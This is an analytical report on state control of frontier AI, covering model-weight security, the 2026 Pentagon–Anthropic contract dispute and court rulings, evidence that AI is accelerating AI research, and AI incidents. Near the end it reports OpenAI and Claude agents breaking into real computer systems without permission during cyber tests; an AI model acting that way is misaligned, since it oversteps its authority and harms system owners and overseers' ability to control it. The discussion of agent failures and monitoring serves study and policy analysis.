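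Officials' response to distillation is a poor guide to how they would respond to a confirmed theft of weights. Distillers misuse a service the company chose to sell, so officials can blame the foreign customer. A theft would show that the company's own defenses had failed, and the obvious remedy would be to require stricter security from that company and its competitors.

### Whether the state would guard weights better

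Government networks get breached too. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, and The Cipher Brief mentions a Chinese intrusion at the State Department. The Army's atomic bomb project had fences, guards and strict rules about who could know what, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design to the Soviet Union. Critics of a merged project add that it would concentrate the best researchers, ideas and weights in one place, where a single spy could take them all.

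Supporters of state control can reply that the government's security should be compared with the companies' actual security. The government already runs networks that have no connection to the internet, employs people who know how foreign intelligence services work, and can keep monitoring staff after hiring them. Security at ordinary State Department offices is a poor guide to how well the government could protect one small, isolated system.

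Concentration can also reduce the number of targets. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one company loses its weights is then 41%, so a merged project with a 30% risk would still be safer by that measure. But an enemy could put all its effort into the merged project, and would probably get a better model by stealing from it than from the weakest of the five companies. Which arrangement is safer depends on risks that nobody can estimate well.

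Government security methods would also have to change to suit AI research. Thiergart points out that the companies depend heavily on foreign engineers, that security clearances take too long, and that few researchers would agree to move to a remote site. A project that lost many of its best people because of tighter security might fall behind even if its weights stayed safe.

The government can require strong security without running the companies. RAND studied compliance rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where the government enforces security standards at organizations it doesn't run. For AI, binding rules of this kind would be level 3, and a civilian regulator could enforce them with technical advice from the NSA. They wouldn't guarantee security, since RAND's list of serious breaches also includes US nuclear power plants.

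## Military use and disputes over its terms

Security agencies can take an interest in a frontier model because it is useful to them, as well as because it is dangerous. Military use could lead to state control in two ways. First, a country's own forces might come to depend on a model and then want power over the company that supplies it. The Cairo Review counts this kind of dependence as a trigger. Second, a rival's forces might show what AI can do, and alarm at home might lead the government to reorganize its own industry, much as the US government reorganized space work after Sputnik. Cheng and Katzke give Chinese drone swarms as an example of this second path.

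Events in 2026 followed most of the first route. The Pentagon valued Anthropic's Claude models, couldn't drop them quickly, and demanded control over the terms of their use. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon banned the company instead of taking it over.

### What the models did in operations

The US military began using Claude in connection with various operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The most detailed public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude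 to analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, though the terms don't show which of these uses took place.

Officials have confirmed very little about particular operations. Fox News (2026) reported that the military acknowledged using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and said people made the final decisions. Newspapers have reported more details, relying on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude, through software from the data company Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Washington Post reported that a Palantir system containing Claude suggested and ranked targets in Iran. If so, the model was close to decisions about using force. The public doesn't know how often officers rejected its suggestions, how many were wrong,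 or whether older software would have produced much the same list.

The Pentagon's timetable is better evidence that it depended on Claude. In March 2026 it gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Officials who thought a supplier might sabotage them during a war would presumably want its products removed within days if they could manage without them, though large bureaucracies replace all software slowly.

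### The argument over two limits

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. The Pentagon accepted these limits for a long time. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years.

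In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

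Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a separate reason for each limit. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may be able to buy location records lawfully, and a model could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of people's lives. A better model could remove the first objection but would make the second more serious.

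Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The disagreement was about who should set the limits. The Pentagon thought the law and the military's leaders should set them, and that no supplier should have a veto.

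Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin described this as an offer to relax the limits, while Michael called it a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Both descriptions are reasonable, since an offer to make exceptions would still leave a commander dependent on someone at the company answering the phone during an attack.

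Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation when commenting to a software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. According to Michael, the executive made the remark near the end of the negotiations, months after the Pentagon first asked for unrestricted use. The operation may have made officials angrier, but it didn't start the dispute.

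### From the ultimatum to the ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

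Lin later pointed out that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The two threats still make sense together as bargaining, because each gave the company more to lose by refusing.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. The United States began striking Iran the following day.

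On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". This sequence is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that Anthropic might sabotage the military, and much easier to explain as an attempt to get a better contract.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, because each designation required a separate challenge. The table follows the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's two case histories, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

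| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A military procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's federal ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation | The second designation |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the measures | 8 April: the appeals court refuses to suspend the designation |
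| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin rules for Anthropic | 25 September: the appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Latest known position | In October, the government's appeal of the March ruling was still open | In November, Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending |

The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or secretly alter a national security system. The Pentagon justified its designation in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. In court, the government largely abandoned this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. No one disputed the evidence that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't change a model or shut it off after delivery.

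The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press. Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for speech, that the government hadn't given Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the designation broke the 2010 law. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington saw the dispute very differently. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. He noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. He concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term,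 not because the company supports AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

The two courts' findings conflict less than their rulings do. Anthropic may have trained a model to refuse some requests even if it cannot access the model after delivery. An unexpected refusal could endanger soldiers whatever its cause, so Katsas pointed to a real risk. But "sabotage" is a strange word for limits that a company states openly in its contract, especially when the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

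Lin had good evidence that the Pentagon wanted to punish Anthropic. Hegseth publicly accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", and a disagreement over military terms can't explain the order that contractors stop using Claude even in their civilian business. That order was part of the California case, while the Washington court was reviewing a narrower designation. Each court could therefore be right about the measure before it, though they clearly disagree about the Pentagon's motives.

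For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from installing it there. Lin's ruling lifted the ban on use by civilian agencies and the order barring contractors from other dealings with Anthropic. Administration officials have not always agreed about the company. In September, Michael said the supply-chain label still applied despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full appeals court to rehear the case because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

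### Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The early forecasts said little about a company refusing the government's terms. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain accepts each new condition in its contract, and Aschenbrenner expects the companies to merge more or less voluntarily. Anthropic's refusal passes the tests for a trigger fairly well. It came before the ban, Trump and Hegseth both cited it, and it is sensible to drop a supplier that might withhold a service. But the government-wide ban fails the test of fit, because a housing regulator's use of Claude had nothing to do with how the military fights.

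Hegseth wanted unrestricted access to Claude, but excluding Anthropic meant ordering his department to stop using it. Any benefit to the Pentagon came from the example this set for other suppliers. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as other customers canceled contracts. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

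In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes the opposing argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military not to buy from such a supplier, but it does little to justify stopping everyone else who works with the military from doing so.

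Hegseth didn't use the Defense Production Act, which would have given the Pentagon far more control, probably because he didn't need to. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and switching to them was easier than going to court to force an unwilling company to cooperate. It is also unclear whether the act would let the government make a company retrain a model that refuses some tasks, which would be much more complicated than removing a sentence from a contract.

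If this explanation is right, compulsion becomes more likely when one company has something its rivals can't supply. The government's reaction to Mythos Preview partly supports this. Ten days after Anthropic announced the model in April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Around the same time, news reports said that NASA, like the NSA, had begun deploying it and that the White House budget office was preparing for other agencies to use it. Lin's March ruling had already blocked the federal ban, which could explain NASA's decision. It explains the NSA's less well, because the Pentagon's second designation was still in force.

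The Pentagon nevertheless reaffirmed its designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), the day after Trump gave the NSA a formal role in judging models like Mythos.

Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act would have been level 4 on the scale of control. Hegseth's order to contractors was closer to level 2, because a defense agency was deciding which private companies could use a commercial model. The remaining designation gives the Pentagon power over its own systems and the contractors who work on them, but not over how Anthropic trains its models or who else it sells them to.

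### Control by contract

When several companies can supply similar models, the government can often get the terms it wants by buying from a company that accepts them. OpenAI said its February agreement allowed all lawful purposes, but that it too opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Its published clause on weapons applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, so the Pentagon could accept it without letting a company set new limits. OpenAI strengthened the wording on surveillance a few days later, after criticism.

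Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to supply its models for classified systems earlier in the week of Hegseth's deadline. In early May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, to use their technology on classified networks. With that many suppliers, losing one is an inconvenience, and the Pentagon has little reason to run any of these companies itself.

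These contracts resemble the soft nationalization that Cheng and Katzke predicted, but only slightly so far. A customer that can use a product for any lawful purpose has ordinary buying power, but it doesn't decide how the supplier trains its next model, which engineers the supplier employs or when the public gets access.

Contracts also do little to protect a company's own limits on use. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms. This undermines the claim that the company held a veto over operations, but it also means Anthropic was defending a promise it couldn't check. Secrecy makes this worse, because government lawyers may decide in private what counts as lawful, and a supplier may never learn that it disagrees with them.

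Even with companies competing, the Pentagon might not find a willing supplier if their employees shared Anthropic's objections. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in both courts, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. The briefs didn't stop either company from working with the Pentagon. If many researchers refused to do the work, that would be a much more serious obstacle, and the Defense Production Act would be a clumsy way to overcome it.

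### Whether a rival's example has moved policy

No rival's use of AI in war is publicly known to have had a comparable effect on American AI companies. The closest case is from October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, citing China's use of advanced computing to modernize its military. The department was responding to a general danger rather than a battlefield success, and the restrictions gave a civilian agency more power over exports without giving the armed forces control of American models.

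In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Days later Meta announced that US defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama, though it may have planned this beforehand. A year later Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. The US government did not take control of either company in response to these reports.

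These were weak tests of the second route, because Chinese forces had not shown an ability that the United States lacked. A Chinese AI system that visibly decided a battle would put far more pressure on Washington.

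## AI that speeds up AI research

Many forecasters treat automated AI research as the decisive trigger for national-security control, because it could bring every other dangerous ability sooner and turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. Unlike a rival's AI winning a battle, it could happen without outsiders knowing, since companies do this work on their own computers, often with models they haven't released.

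### How a lead of months could grow

The feedback loop starts when a company uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. That work produces a better model, which does the next round of research faster.

Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and both progress at the same speed. If only the leader doubles its speed, its lead grows to eighteen months within a year, measured at the old speed. If the leader keeps accelerating, then before other countries catch up, its government might get weapons they can't counter. Officials in *AI 2027* fear this even with a lead of only six months. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the prospect of such a lead also gives companies a strong incentive to remove people from the research process, so a government may come to fear its own leading company as well as a foreign one.

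The lead lasts only if followers can't copy the leader's work. Research secrets are hard to guard, and open-weight models have stayed within several months of the leading models in hacking ability. Officials who believed that AI could keep speeding up its own development would therefore have an even stronger reason to take over the companies' security.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

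A simple model from the economics of research shows what the argument depends on:

(dS/dt)/S = c·R^λ·S^(−β)

S is the software level, or how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of S over time, t. R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the starting speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, while a lower value means researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

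When people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so R may rise in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises as the software improves if λ/β is above 1 and falls if λ/β is below 1.

The table assumes that the first doubling of S takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

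| Doubling | λ = 1, β = 0.5 (ratio 2) | λ = β (ratio 1) | λ = 0.5, β = 1 (ratio 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |

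Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. In the fast case the formula implies infinite improvement after 41 months, which is impossible, so some limit must stop the loop before then. The model is useful for showing whether progress speeds up or slows down at first, but not for predicting how much the software eventually improves.

Nobody knows the ratio well. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organization Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of about 1.2. That range includes both a loop that fades quickly and one that explodes. The evidence comes mostly from periods when people did the research and computing power was also growing, so it is hard to separate the effect of effort from the effect of more chips.

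### Computing power as a brake

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company can't double its chips as easily as it can copy a program. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labor and computing power matter about equally. If labor becomes nine times as fast while computing power stays fixed, improvements come only three times as fast, the square root of nine. Under this assumption, research effort in the growth model would rise only with the square root of S, so λ/β would have to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. An estimate of λ/β therefore means little unless readers know whether research effort includes computing power.

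Cotra also estimates how much faster labor must be for the overall pace of progress to double. Part of that progress comes from using more computing power to train models. If this part hasn't sped up, software improvements have to come perhaps two to three times as fast, and labor has to be four to nine times as fast. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's rough guess is that labor has to be ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. If these figures are right, AI already makes individual researchers much faster, but the company's overall progress speeds up far less.

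Other work can also become a bottleneck. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the engineer gets at most twice as much done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The company now has Claude review changes too, which removes one delay but makes people less likely to catch a mistake that Claude makes when writing the code and misses when reviewing it.

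### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic reported on 4 June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

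Claude does best on research when someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so these numbers don't mean that training a frontier model became 52 times faster.

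The company also tested research judgment, which is harder to measure. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step from the same point. A second copy of Claude, acting as judge and shown how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. This evidence suggests that Claude may give good second opinions in difficult moments but would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

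### What agents fail to do alone

Most tests of automated research give an agent a fixed measure to improve and score the result automatically. Agents have beaten human experts on some of these tasks, such as optimizing models at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that such tests leave out much of a researcher's job, including choosing what to investigate and recognizing that an approach has failed. A few developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. An acceptance is weak evidence of ability, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes.

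Kirgis and colleagues tried another method. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, whose findings the agents couldn't look up. Each agent worked from one paper and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' human authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

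The agents failed mostly through poor judgment. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. When AI reviewers kept telling them that their drafts weren't good enough, the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers who scored the papers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, but bias is unlikely to explain scores this low.

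### METR's investigation and the forecast that followed

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

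The main public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores that includes models Anthropic hasn't released. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

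The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', in which case the lower figure could understate the speed-up at Anthropic. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

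Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecast forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

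METR's report influenced the new forecast more than anything else. Lifland and colleagues interpret it as showing that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. As recently as February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

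The other methods give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but several of them use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's own reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 1.9 figure were actually 1.3, several of the forecast dates would move later.

### Why the evidence conflicts

Kirgis's group tested whether a model could replace a researcher, while METR estimated how much faster a company moves when its researchers have models. Both results can be true, because a person who picks the question and notices dead ends can hand the rest to an agent that would have failed alone. The models also differed, since METR's data included unreleased models up to October, whereas Kirgis's main test used one that Anthropic had already replaced.

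The growth model applies to both situations, but its assumption that research effort rises in proportion to S fits better once AI can also supply the judgment. Until then, people remain a scarce input, and the loop should be weaker. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from many small improvements rather than brilliant ideas, so even a model with mediocre judgment could speed it up a lot. METR's findings support this, but they don't show that the speed-up will keep growing, which the forecasts of a lasting lead require.

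### What the companies promised to do

All three leading developers have thresholds for automated research. The entries below for OpenAI and Google come from their 2025 policies, as do the measures Anthropic requires. Anthropic's threshold is the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra describes it.

| Company | Threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | At least enough security to stop states from stealing the weights |
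| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | A halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Security at about RAND's SL3 |
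| Google, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Security at about RAND's SL4 |

Most of these measures would make a fast-improving model harder to steal without slowing its improvement. In these versions, only OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a company to stop, and a company that stops alone gives its competitors time to catch up.

Anthropic is the closest to its threshold. In a stock-market filing in early November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic already meets it. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds as not reached. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by the end of 2027.

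It is hard to tell whether a company has crossed such a line. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version, which METR read, put the best estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. No current method can tell 1.97 from 2, so the company's judgment decided the answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

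### How officials would find out

Officials who relied on public models could easily miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public scores alone fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A government therefore has to rely on what companies tell it or send people in to check.

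Federal rules do little to make companies tell the government when AI is speeding up their research. Biden's 2023 reporting rule for the largest training runs is no longer in force. In October 2024, he told the Commerce Department's testing center to check whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models. This made automated research an official security concern, but the testing was voluntary. The June 2026 order offers access to models before release and a test of their hacking ability, but a company could use a model for research for months without either applying.

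California comes closer with its 2025 law SB 53, which requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But that office is not an intelligence agency, and the companies write the summaries themselves. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also promised to notify the federal government when a model needed stronger protection than the company's basic standard, but that commitment was voluntary.

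One of the plainest warnings appeared in a prospectus, because securities law requires a company to disclose serious risks to investors before it sells shares. Anyone in the government could read the filing, but officials can't learn from a sentence in a prospectus how fast the models are improving or what they can do.

Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, which would let elected legislators act first. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and a company with that worry would prefer to brief officials in secret. Security agencies already have the cleared staff and protected rooms for such briefings, so they could become the main source of advice on automated research before anyone had decided that they should control that research.

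Learning about the speed-up is only level 1 on the scale of control. It leads to higher levels if officials conclude that the company can't protect its research or that a foreign rival is about to achieve the same speed-up. Aschenbrenner's merged project and the consolidation in *AI 2027* each depend on one of these fears. A finding that the pace of progress has doubled is harder to act on than a theft, because it is an estimate with a wide range and the doubling doesn't happen on a particular day.

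### Anthropic's call for an option to slow down

Anthropic's June article also argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that safety research and public institutions could keep up. The company expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It didn't offer to stop alone, because that would only change which company was in front.

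Under the proposal, well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic compares this with arms control and considers it harder, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and a developer that cheats might take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations published a response arguing that even this account understated the barriers to control.

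Anthropic planned to discuss self-improving AI with lawmakers in the following months, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI had published its own concerns in December 2025. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies later asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development.

Such a pause would probably increase the government's control even if its supporters didn't want that, because no private company can inspect a Chinese competitor's data centers or make it stop training. Verification would also require inspectors inside American companies, which is level 3 if the companies can't refuse, and intelligence agencies would have to look for hidden training runs abroad. Civilians could run the domestic inspections, as they do at nuclear power plants. So far the administration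 has moved away from a pause, and Clayton rejected Amodei's slowdown in September.

### How fast institutions can use faster AI

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. All three also took part in Kirgis's study. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks where a computer can check the answer and on open-ended work. They advise reforming institutions and making society more resilient to attacks and failures.

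If they are right, a lead in AI research would turn into military power much more slowly than the forecasts assume. Armed forces have to buy equipment, train people and learn to trust a new system before it changes how they fight. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days just to remove Claude from its computers. Anthropic similarly expects human institutions to set the pace of change in the wider economy for most people, even if AI research moves as fast as its computers allow.

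The argument is less convincing for hacking, where a new model can be useful within days and an attacker doesn't need the victim's institutions to adapt. It is also about AI's actual effects, while state control depends on the effects officials expect. A president who believed a rival was months from an unbeatable lead might act even if the rival's generals would need ten years to use it.

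## Major accidents, attacks and losses of control

After a disaster, officials can point to victims, a date and often someone to blame, while a president worried about a rival's AI research has to rely on estimates. Political scientists have studied for decades how governments respond to disasters, mostly hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

### How a disaster changes policy

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) popularized the term "focusing event" for a disaster or crisis that pushes an issue onto the government's agenda. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. Specialists may spend years refining a proposal that nobody in power wants. A disaster can lead officials to take it up, though the opportunity often passes within months. Kingdon thought an event rarely has this effect alone, and that it has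 more influence if it confirms an existing fear or follows several similar events.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland made the idea testable. He defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, with the harm falling on an identifiable place or group. Officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time, so the industry can't settle on an explanation before its critics have one.

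The Exxon Valdez oil spill had all of these features. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and released about 11 million gallons of oil. People saw dying birds on television and heard that the captain had been drinking. Congress had been arguing over oil-spill liability since the 1970s and already had proposals to work from. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Hurricanes often do more damage, but Birkland found a weaker policy response to them, partly because few organized groups were pressing for a particular reform.

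This research is better at explaining when a government acts than who gets the new power. A president might turn to a security agency instead of a civilian regulator if an AI disaster involves a hostile actor, a threat that continues after the first harm, or evidence that officials can't show the public.

### What AI agents did in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and one was unreleased, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

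The disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, where it found three cases of Claude models getting into real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these to a misconfigured outside test environment that left internet access open. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch, which contained a fourth break-in, from January, SecurityWeek reported.

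More cases followed, involving agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) from both companies.

| Made public in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | New calls for curbs on AI; Senate testimony in September |
| 30 July | Claude models entered real systems in three incidents | Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models |
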